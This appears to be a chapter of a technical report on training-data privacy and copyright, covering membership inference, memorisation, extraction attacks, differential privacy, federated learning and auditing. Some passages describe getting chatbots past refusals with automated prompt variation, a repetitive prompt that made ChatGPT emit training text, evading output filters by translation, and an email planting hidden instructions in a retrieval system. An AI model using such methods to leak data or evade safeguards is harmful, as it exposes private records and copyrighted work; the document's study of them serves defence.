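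Detecting whether a letter is in the collection a model searches is probably easier than detecting a training record, because the letter's whole text is in the input when the model answers. Adding a million other letters doesn't weaken the signal, as long as the search still finds the right one. Detection is also easier to prevent, because the operator can check who is asking before the search runs and can delete a letter from the collection. Neither is possible for a record that has already shaped the weights.

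### Membership inference as evidence of use

Authors and publishers would like to use the same methods to show that a developer trained on their work without permission. They may have no case without this evidence, but it may not be enough to win. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) notes that a US court held in 2025 that Anthropic's training on books did not violate copyright law. A court also needs stronger evidence than a privacy attacker does. An employer may act on a 53% chance that a record was in the training data, but a judge needs to know how often the method gives a positive result for developers who did not train on the work.

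Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can work out how often a test wrongly flags a work as part of a commercial model's training data. Measuring this would require training the same model many times without the disputed work and counting how often the test still flagged it. Outsiders don't know the training data or the method, and retraining a large model costs too much anyway.

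Researchers have tried several substitutes for this experiment. Some measure false positives on texts published after the model's training ended, which brings back the problem of dates. Others compare texts from just before and just after the cut-off, such as research papers from two neighbouring months. That limits the test to works from one month, and if the developer collected its papers a year earlier, none of the supposed members would be in the training data.

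A publisher can also test whether a model trained on a published work by comparing the probability the model gives that work with the probability it gives unreleased drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that this test can wrongly implicate a developer. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter", and a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model would still give the published version a higher probability than one about Leo Osborne, because it trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about Harry Potter.

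The OLMo 2 experiment measured a smaller version of this effect. Research papers that the researchers never inserted also became about 4% more predictable per token because the model had trained on other papers. That was almost twice the effect of inserting a paper itself.

It is also hard to define what counts as use. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member, so an accused developer could discredit the test in court by demonstrating those mistakes. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that an unused article may overlap heavily with the training data, while a lightly edited copy of a used one no longer matches it. A developer could exploit this by paraphrasing the training text. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership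 Inference for Copyright Auditing* reports that paraphrasing undermines the attacks because they depend mostly on exact wording.

The base-rate problem also arises when testing large numbers of documents. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a million candidate documents, of which 1,000 are members of the training data. A test that finds 80% of members and wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members would correctly flag 800 documents and wrongly flag about 999. The paper proposes controlling the share of flagged documents that are non-members.

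Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, offer the most developed reply. They split each document into passages, combine the evidence from all of them, and compare the result with documents known to be absent from the training data. If a disputed book is also absent and otherwise comparable to 999 such documents, the chance that it scores higher than at least 990 of them is at most 1%. The method can also test a whole collection, or list suspect works while keeping the expected share of false accusations below a chosen limit.

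The guarantee depends on having truly comparable non-members, which Zhang, Das and colleagues consider unobtainable. Niu and colleagues calculate the error that results from an imperfect match, but someone still has to establish how imperfect the match is. Niu and colleagues also tune the method on documents whose status the auditor knows, and suggest getting these from the developer. That suits a voluntary audit, but in a lawsuit a developer willing to provide them could instead say whether the book was in the training data.

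Collections are more promising than single works because chance differences between documents average out. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The researchers would have needed 87 pairs if their only comparison had been the published model from before that training stage. Both figures rely on the coin toss that decided which document in each pair to insert, and existing books have no such pairs.

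### Evidence planted in advance

A data owner can supply the missing randomness by marking the data before publishing it. Zhang, Das and colleagues consider three kinds of proof sound, and two of them require this marking.

One is a canary, a random string that nobody has a reason to quote. A news site could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article. There are a billion possible numbers. If the one it used is among the million that the model finds most likely, the probability of this happening by luck is at most one in a thousand. In general:

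*false-positive rate ≤ k / number of possible strings*

Here *k* is the worst rank that still counts as a detection. The calculation needs no retraining, because the site's random choice cannot have affected a model that never trained on the article. A practical weakness is that a developer that strips hidden code or odd-looking strings from its data also removes the canary.

Watermarks are hidden statistical patterns that AI providers can put into their models' answers. They are harder to remove because they run through the whole text. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite research that detected them with high confidence when only 5% of the training text was marked. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports detecting 73.4% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, for a 7-billion-parameter model with a 10% share of marked text. It argues that the ratio of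 these figures, about 73, far exceeds the 10 that forensic statisticians commonly call strong evidence. That is true of each result taken alone, but if only one in a hundred accused developers had used the text, 43% of the positive results would be right. Few publishers could also supply as much as 10% of a large model's training data.

*STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a method for much smaller collections. The owner makes several watermarked rephrasings of a dataset, publishes one and keeps the others private, then checks whether the model favours the published version. In the paper's experiments, each inserted set of 1,000 test questions made up less than 0.001% of the training text. The method raised no false alarms on models that were not trained on the data.

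The remaining kind of proof is to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word, which it would almost never do by chance. Of the three, only this one is available to an author whose book was published years ago without a marker in it.

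## Recovering training data from a model

When a model reproduces a long passage word for word, it gives the author evidence that the developer used the text, but it also leaks any private data in the passage.

### Why models memorise

Training lowers the loss on every token, including tokens that follow no pattern. Suppose a patient's letter contains a random ten-digit number. A model that hasn't stored the number can do no better than give each digit a probability of 1/10, so the loss is 10 × log 10, or about 23. It can bring the loss close to zero only by storing the digits. The same is true of passwords, phone numbers and access keys, which is why memorisation is a security problem.

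Models mostly memorise text that occurs many times in their training data, though, because each repetition adds to the effect, as the OLMo 2 experiment showed. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that the seven largest models tested had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's novel *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce a few parts of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including the passages where he quotes the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

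The model also needs enough parameters to store the data. The 41 numbers in the hospital group's model can't hold the 820,000 values in its training table, but a neural network with a million weights could hold many of them. Large language models train on far more text than they can store, so they memorise only some of it. Larger models generally memorise more than smaller ones trained on the same data.

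### Stored text and extractable text

A model has memorised a text when the text is stored in its weights, and extraction means getting that text out with a particular prompt. A successful extraction proves that the model memorised the text, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, since another prompt might work.

The usual test takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it continues with the other 50. Models choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculated the probability of success:

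*p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀*

Each factor is the probability of one correct token, given all the text before it. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of only 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if *p* was at least 0.1%, or about one success per thousand attempts. Reaching that threshold requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

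This is a strict standard. In a novel published after the models' training ended, no passage reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

How much text an attacker can extract also depends on how much of it they already have. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of *Beloved* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Someone who has the first page of a confidential document may therefore be able to extract much more of the second page than someone without it.

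### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In an early experiment, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated text with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They picked out the samples that looked memorised, checked them by hand and found about 600 training examples.

Milad Nasr and colleagues replaced the manual check with a program in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). The program compared a model's output with a huge collection of web text and counted every matching sequence of 50 tokens. It found 165,628 different matching sequences for GPT-2. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 600, because the sequences overlap and a single memorised passage of 100 tokens contains 51 of them. Still, the manual check had clearly missed most of what the model would reproduce.

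ChatGPT seemed to leak much less, partly because its developers had trained it to hold a conversation rather than continue a given text. This training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. The researchers found that a repetitive prompt could make ChatGPT abandon its conversational style, after which it produced training text at 150 times its normal rate. The longest passage was just over 4,000 characters.

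### Whole books from open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. For each book, the researchers calculated the extraction probability of a 100-token passage, then moved forward ten characters and repeated the calculation until the end of the book. They then measured how much of the book lay in passages above a chosen probability.

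| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at 1% or more | The same book, at 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, at 1% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was one of the authors who sued Meta over its use of books. Less than 2% of his book could be extracted even from the two largest Llama models in the comparison, and the same was true of most of the 200 books.

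Averages are therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular work a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. The extractable amount also varies between models of similar size. About 49% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 4% to 6% from models by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. A developer's choices about data and training clearly matter, but outsiders can't tell which ones caused this difference.

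Extracting a book in pieces requires already having half of it to use as prompts, so the researchers also tried to generate all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words. They searched for the most probable continuation and fed the model's output back to it as context, adding only the chapter headings. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers call this an extreme case. It also required full control over how the model's words are selected, which anyone who downloads the weights has but API customers usually lack.

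### Books from commercial chatbots

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, did something similar with four commercial models in August and September 2025. They tried to extract 13 books, 11 of which were still in copyright in the United States. They gave the model the opening of each book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. To exclude coincidental matches, they counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words.

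Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a program that varied the request automatically until one version got through. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Attempts needed to get past refusals | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the follow-up requests |
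|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers recovered almost the whole text of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them in copyright. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% or less. They could not get any model past the opening of one of the 13 books, or of a novel from July 2025 that they included as a check because it was too new to be in the training data.

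The 4% recovered from GPT-4.1 is still about 3,200 words, and extraction stopped there more because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter than because it had stored no more of the text. The researchers recovered more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later accepted the identical one, so a safety test that sends each prompt once could record a refusal where an attacker who kept trying would get the text.

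Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these results, since they tuned the settings separately for each one and usually report a single run. They told the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period. All four companies have released newer models since, so the experiment doesn't show how much text the method would extract from today's chatbots.

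### Images and individual records

Image generators can memorise training images too. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, using the captions of the 350,000 images repeated most often in its training data. They generated 500 images for each caption and looked for captions that kept producing nearly the same picture. They found about 100 near-copies of training images. An attacker needs the captions, or good guesses at them, and enough computing power to generate millions of pictures.

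Model inversion produces less exact results but requires the attacker to know less. Against a face-recognition model, the attacker starts with a blank or random image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the model's confidence that the image shows a certain person. In 2015, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues recovered recognisable faces this way with only a name and access to the model. The attacker needs either the model's confidence scores or its weights, from which they can calculate how to change each pixel. The attack is most dangerous when each label stands for one person, because a broader label such as "cat" would produce only a vaguely typical cat.

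Inversion can also fill in a missing fact about someone. Suppose the hospital group's model includes treatment for drug addiction, and an attacker knows everything else about a patient, including that she came back within 30 days. The model gives a risk of 0.6 if she had the treatment and 0.3 if she didn't. If 5% of similar patients have had it, the chance that she did is:

*(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 9.5%*

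The attacker's estimate has nearly doubled, but the guess is still probably wrong. The calculation would work just as well for a patient whose record the hospital never used.

An attacker who knows almost all of the training data can do much better. Suppose a developer fits the house-price formula to three sales by making the sum of the squared gaps as small as possible, and again gets *w* = 3,000 and *b* = 10,000. The attacker knows two of the sales: 50 square metres for 161,000 and 100 square metres for 311,000. Both prices are 1,000 above the model's estimate. With this method of fitting, the gaps always add up to zero, so the third house must have sold for 2,000 below its estimate. The gaps multiplied by the floor areas also add up to zero:

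*1,000 × 50 + 1,000 × 100 − 2,000 × x = 0*

The third house therefore measures 75 square metres and sold for 233,000. Few attackers know every record but one, and the calculation is much harder for a neural network. But an insider at a data supplier might know almost that much, and differential privacy assumes this kind of attacker.

In federated learning, the hospitals share changes to the weights instead of records, but these changes can also reveal patient data. For the readmission model, the change calculated from a single patient is proportional to (*p* − *y*) × *x* for each weight and to (*p* − *y*) for the constant *b*, where *p* is the predicted risk, *y* is 1 if the patient came back and 0 otherwise, and *x* is the patient's value for that feature. Dividing the first by the second gives the exact value of *x*, so anyone who receives the changes can recover all 40 values. Averaging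 the changes over many patients before sharing them makes this far harder.

### Fine-tuning data and document stores

The small datasets and repeated passes that make fine-tuning data easier to detect also make it easier to extract. If the hospital group fine-tuned a language model on 20,000 discharge letters in five passes, a consultant's phone number that appeared in 400 letters would appear 2,000 times during training. The names and diagnoses of patients with frequent admissions would also recur.

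The attacker may also know how the documents begin. Any clinic that receives discharge letters knows their standard layout, and could prompt the model with a realistic opening that includes a patient's name. The experiment with *Beloved* suggests that this context would help the attacker. The group can lower the risk by removing names and numbers before training.

In a system that looks up documents while answering, the model can copy a retrieved letter from its input on the first attempt, whether or not it has memorised anything. An outsider may also be able to plant a document containing hidden instructions, such as an email with instructions to include other messages in the model's reply. If the search runs with administrator permissions, one such email could expose the whole collection.

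It also matters legally whether a chatbot's answer came from its weights or from a document it looked up. In a case between the Hungarian publisher Like Company and Google, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* reports that he advised the court to concentrate on the articles Gemini retrieved from the web. In his opinion, which doesn't bind the court, an answer may infringe the publisher's rights if it recognisably reuses so much of an article's wording that the user no longer needs the original.

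### How common extraction is in ordinary use

OpenAI says that its models learn statistical relationships and keep no copies that someone could simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). A Google spokesperson likewise said that Gemini learns linguistic patterns to generate original outputs, according to Business Standard's *Google Gemini may infringe publishers' rights, EU court adviser says*. In a lawsuit by music publishers, Anthropic argued in April 2026 that users, not the company, cause any output of song lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

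The developers' description of the models is incomplete, because a model that reproduces 6,658 words of a novel almost exactly has stored those words in some form, whatever else it has learned. The developers do have a point about ordinary use. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot hundreds of times to continue a novel, and Cooper and colleagues agree that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

The number of users also matters. If a passage has an extraction probability of 0.1%, one user will probably never see it, but a million users who entered the same opening would get about 1,000 copies. Some ordinary requests also lead directly to memorised text. Song lyrics are short and appear on many websites, so a user who asks for the chorus of a hit song may well get it.

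The best evidence of how often users receive copied text would be a large sample of real conversations, which the companies hold. Without it, nobody outside the companies can say what the rate is. The rate in ordinary use matters less for security, because an attacker looking for a password can keep trying after thousands of failed attempts.

### Rulings on memorisation

On November 11, 2025, a Munich court held that a model which has memorised song lyrics contains a copy of them. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, brought the case over nine songs. It had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics with simple prompts, and the answers matched closely enough to convince the court that the lyrics were in the model, without the court needing to know exactly what OpenAI had trained on.

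According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), the court accepted that the EU's data mining exception covers preparing training data, but not memorisation during training. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. It allowed that responsibility might shift to a user who "provoked" a copy, but simple requests like GEMA's did not count as provocation. OpenAI appealed, and the law firm Hogan Lovells' case entry, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the higher regional court.

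A week before the Munich decision, the High Court in London had taken a different view, ruling that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of pictures belonging to the photo agency Getty Images. The judge held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained or stored the work, and that this model never had, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. Getty received permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* said in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case.

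The Munich court has since gone further in a 2026 case that GEMA brought against the music generator Suno. It compared memorisation to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store an inexact version of the original, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The comparison fits the experiments fairly well for heavily memorised works, but it would be misleading for most books, from which researchers could extract almost nothing.

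American courts have not settled whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Two judges ruled in favour of Anthropic and Meta in 2025, but Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of authors had shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

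Under such a test, refusals and filters might affect whether a chatbot counts as containing a copy, even though they don't change the weights. A developer that published the weights would lose that protection, because anyone could download them and run the model without the filters.

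## Reducing leakage of training data and measuring what remains

A model can't leak a record that never influenced it, so the easiest protection is to leave sensitive records out of the training data. Filters and tests then have to deal with whatever the earlier steps missed.

### Preparing the data

If the hospital group's readmission model predicts almost as well without patients' postcodes, the group should leave them out, because a postcode makes a patient easier to recognise in a leaked table or log. Removing whole patient records can increase leakage, because attackers can more easily tell whether a record was used in training when the training set is smaller. The group should therefore look for columns to remove before it removes records.

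Removing personal data from discharge letters means replacing names, addresses and numbers with placeholders. Software can find phone numbers by their format, but names need a trained recogniser, which makes mistakes. If 20,000 letters contain five names each and the software catches 99% of them, 1,000 names remain. It will also delete some words it shouldn't, such as the "Parkinson" in Parkinson's disease, so a model trained on those letters learns less medicine. The remaining text can still identify people: a letter about an 84-year-old retired lighthouse keeper with a rare blood disorder can identify the patient without a name. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) cite three studies in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* to support their view that simple anonymisation gives too little protection.

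Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, helps because repetition strongly increases memorisation. A program can find identical letters by comparing their hashes, but to find near-copies it has to look for long runs of words that several letters share. This takes computing time and can remove text that ought to be common, such as standard advice on wound care. Deduplication only partly reduces memorisation, according to research cited by Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*. A program that compares whole letters will also overlook a consultant's phone number that appears in 400 otherwise different letters, so the group has to search for repeated numbers separately.

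### Differential privacy

Differential privacy compares what happens when a developer trains with a certain record and without it. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce many different models. A training method is differentially private if, for every dataset, every record and every set *S* of possible models:

*P(model is in S, trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(model is in S, trained without it) + δ*

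The same must hold with the two cases swapped. A smaller epsilon (ε) means one record can make less difference. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. It must be far below one divided by the number of records, because a developer who published one randomly chosen file out of 20,000 would meet the definition with a delta of 1/20,000.

Now let *S* be all the models that would lead an attacker to conclude that the record was in the training data. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

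*true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ*

This limit holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, and even if the attacker knows every other record. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant's record is in an HIV clinic's training data, and an attack then flags the applicant. Leaving delta aside, the guarantee allows at most the following:

| Epsilon | Members an attack can find at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Chance that the flagged applicant was in the data |
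|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 45% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 86% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.7% |

At epsilon 8, the formula gives a maximum of 298% of members, which rules nothing out.

### How private training works

The usual method is DP-SGD, which modifies ordinary training. Ordinary training repeatedly takes a random batch of records and calculates each record's gradient, which shows how changing the weights would affect the model's error on that record. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average error.

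In the readmission model, each patient's gradient is 41 numbers. DP-SGD treats them as an arrow and limits its length. If the limit is 1 and a patient with a very unusual history has a gradient of length 5, the software divides all 41 numbers by 5. After this step, called clipping, no patient can shift the batch's total by more than 1.

The software adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to each of the 41 totals. Suppose the noise is typically about 1. If a pattern moves the gradients of 200 patients by 0.1 each in the same direction, the total moves by 20, which stands out clearly from the noise. Any one patient's contribution is no larger than the noise.

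A single noisy step reveals little, but thousands of steps could add up, so the software also tracks the total privacy loss. Adding the epsilons of all the steps gives an upper bound on that loss. More precise methods give a smaller bound, partly because each patient is in only a few of the batches. Training has to stop when the total reaches the planned limit. If the group later trains the model further on the same records, it has to add the privacy loss from that training to the total.

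In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (June 2026) presented JAX Privacy, a free, open-source library from Google, as a way for companies to privately fine-tune models on their own data. Private fine-tuning doesn't protect the data used to pretrain the original model, though, and that model may already have memorised some of it.

### What the guarantee covers

Google used the same library to train VaultGemma, an open-weight language model with one billion parameters. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an epsilon of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. In a shorter account, also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appeared in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appeared in many. They consider protection for each user better when it is clear which data belong to which user.

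If a group training a model on hospital letters uses differential privacy to protect each letter with an epsilon of 1, a patient with ten letters has an epsilon of up to 10. The group can avoid this by treating all of a patient's letters as one record, or limit it by using only a few letters from each patient.

Duplicate documents weaken the guarantee in the same way. Some documents appear up to seven times in VaultGemma's training mixture, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Multiplying the epsilon for one copy by seven gives 14 for all of them together. Che and colleagues calculate that the worst case for repeated records is milder than this multiplication suggests, but it still gets worse with every copy.

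The differential privacy guarantee also limits extraction, and even a large epsilon can help. Che and colleagues show that the chance of extracting a secret depends on how easily an attacker could have guessed it without the model. If delta is zero, access to the model can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most *e^ε*, which is about 2,981 at epsilon 8. An attacker with one guess at a random ten-digit number then has at most a three in ten million chance of success. For a random four-digit code the limit is about 30%, and for a yes-or-no secret, such as whether a patient came back, there is no useful limit.

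If the ten-digit number occurs in two records, the limit rises from three in ten million to about one in 1,100. If it occurs in three, there is practically no limit. Private training therefore does not remove the need to search the data for repeated numbers.

### Why large epsilons often work in practice

Models trained with a large epsilon often resist the known membership attacks. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, compared five defences that offer no guarantee with DP-SGD. They added so little noise in DP-SGD that epsilon was in the thousands or higher, too large to give a meaningful guarantee. At similar accuracy, DP-SGD still leaked much less than the other defences. One of those defences scrambled the model's confidence scores, and the researchers bypassed it with an attack that used only the predicted labels. Another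 trained the final model on synthetic images instead of the private ones, yet the attack found 72.2% of the planted records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

*DIME* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators. Five attacks identified 10% to 22% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 1%, but at most 1.8% when the generators were trained with DP-SGD. The attacks did no better at epsilon 10 than at epsilon 1.

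*Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. The formal guarantee assumes an attacker who knows every record but one, while a real attacker might know only that the developer chose half the people on a certain list. The paper calculates what such an attacker could achieve against the exponential mechanism, a standard private method for choosing among a fixed set of options. For some populations, an epsilon of 7.5 kept the realistic attacker from being right more than 52.5% of the time, which is as much protection as an epsilon of 0.1 would give against the worst-case attacker. At an epsilon of 7.5, the worst-case attacker could be right more than 99.9% of the time.

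These figures don't carry over directly to DP-SGD, which works differently. In the simulations, the extra protection shrank as the population became more varied, because unusual people were easier to spot. In a hospital, those would be the patients with rare conditions.

A good test result at epsilon 8 is therefore evidence only about the attacks and records that the testers tried. A better-informed attacker, such as a data supplier who already holds most of the records, could learn more. If the hospital group wants to promise patients protection that new attacks can't break, it needs an epsilon of about 1 or 2 for each patient.

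### The cost in accuracy

VaultGemma shows what such a small epsilon costs when a developer trains a language model from scratch. Ramesh and colleagues tested it further by having models write encyclopedia articles on given topics. Software split each article into separate claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article. The table shows percentages of correct answers or claims:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (not private) | GPT-2 XL (2019, not private) |
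|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending to a passage | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

According to Sinha and McKenna, VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the design and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. The most worrying result is that VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 on the science articles. GPT-2 had never trained on them, because they were all written after its release, but VaultGemma probably had.

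Private training also takes more computing power. Larger batches reduce the effect of the noise, so VaultGemma used batches of about 518,000 sequences on 2,048 of Google's chips. Sinha and McKenna advise training a much smaller model with much larger batches than developers would normally use.

Google tested its private model on about a million samples of training text and could not detect any memorisation, whereas every non-private Gemma model it tested had memorised some.

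A hospital is more likely to fine-tune an existing model. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics that were mostly new to the model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Fine-tuning with differential privacy raised it to 33.8% at an epsilon of 16. At an epsilon of 8 the share was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. The model kept its knowledge from pretraining, so the main loss was in what it could learn from the new articles.

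The privately trained models also generated false claims where they failed to learn the true ones, because the noise spreads a model's probabilities over more possible words, including wrong ones. A measure of general fluency may not reveal these errors, because the private models often scored better on it while getting more facts wrong.

The readmission model should lose much less accuracy, because thousands of patients influence most of its 41 numbers. Private fine-tuning is a poor choice for a chatbot that has to state facts from patients' letters. Keeping the letters in a searchable collection and checking who is asking would be better.

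### Federated learning

ENISA recommends federated learning when several organisations would otherwise have to pool sensitive records. With hospitals, for example, a coordinator sends each one the current model weights. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and sends back the changes to the weights. The coordinator averages these changes and starts the next round. The hospitals never pool their patient records, so a contractor cannot lose a combined table of them.

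The changes can still reveal information about patients, and a change calculated from a single patient reveals all 40 of that patient's values. Averaging over a larger batch hides common features better than rare ones. Suppose only one patient in a batch has a rare disease. The change to that feature's weight depends on the sum of (*p* − *y*) × *x* over the batch, and *x* is zero for everyone else. After one training step, the change therefore depends only on this patient's *p* − *y*, which is negative if the patient came back within 30 days and positive otherwise.

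Secure aggregation hides each hospital's changes from the coordinator. Every pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its change and the other subtracts. With three hospitals and one weight, it could look like this:

| Hospital | Real change | Random numbers | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +70 − 20 | 53 |
| B | 5 | −70 + 45 | −20 |
| C | 4 | +20 − 45 | −21 |
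| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The coordinator learns the total but not what each hospital contributed. If a hospital drops out partway through, the random numbers no longer cancel, so practical systems need a way to recover the missing numbers. The coordinator also can't inspect a single hospital's changes, so it is less likely to notice if an attacker has tampered with them.

The total can reveal too much. If only one patient in all three hospitals has the disease, the total still shows whether that patient came back. Hospitals A and B could also subtract their own changes from the total to find hospital C's. The finished model leaks about as much as one trained on pooled records, so the hospitals still need differential privacy to limit what it reveals.

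### Filtering the answers

An output filter can compare each answer with an index of the training text and block any answer that repeats, for example, 50 tokens in a row. This stops most accidental copying, but it adds a short delay and blocks some harmless quotations. Che and colleagues note that filters mask memorised text without removing it. An attacker might get past a filter by asking the model to translate a memorised letter or write it in capitals.

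A filter can also help an attacker with membership inference. If a chatbot will repeat any passage on request except those in the filter's index, a blocked passage was probably in the training data.

ETSI requires developers to keep non-public training data inside the training and development environments, but a filter in the live service needs a copy of the text or at least hashes of it. Hashes are safer, though someone who stole them could hash a standard letter with different names filled in and check which versions match. For the discharge letters, it would be easier to block anything that looks like a phone number or patient number, because this needs no index.

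### Testing before release

ETSI's provision 5.2.5-4 recommends testing what a model's outputs reveal but gives no method for doing so. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes a method the hospital group could adapt if it did fine-tune a chatbot on its letters. The test relies on canaries, in this case whole invented texts, so the group would have to plan it before training.

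Mitchell and colleagues at Google had a language model write 6,000 canaries with its randomness turned up, which produced odd but mostly readable text. They put a random half into a collection of company emails, kept the other half as controls, and fine-tuned a model on the collection. In some tests on privately trained models, these canaries were the only kind that showed a significant leak, so a test with the wrong canaries could make a leaky model look safe.

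Canaries should also resemble the most exposed records. Aerni and colleagues attacked an image recogniser at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and identified 4% of its training images overall, but the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images included mislabelled ones, such as people labelled "truck". The hospital could plant letters about invented patients with very unusual combinations of illnesses.

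It might plant 500 such letters and keep 3,000 as controls, enough for a rough measure at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The controls never enter the training data, so having many of them does no harm to the model. For the membership test, it calculates a score for each letter:

*score = log(probability from the fine-tuned model) − log(probability from the original model)*

The group sets the cut-off so that the test flags only three of the 3,000 controls. If the test also flags 30 of the 500 planted letters, the true-positive rate is 6%, which is 60 times the false-positive rate of 0.1%. A guarantee with delta close to zero would allow that ratio only if epsilon were at least log 60, about 4.1. If the group had trained with a claimed epsilon of 1, it should look for a mistake in its software. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes this way of disproving a claimed epsilon.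 The group would need to allow for chance, because three controls are very few, and to use only letters planted once, because repetition weakens the guarantee.

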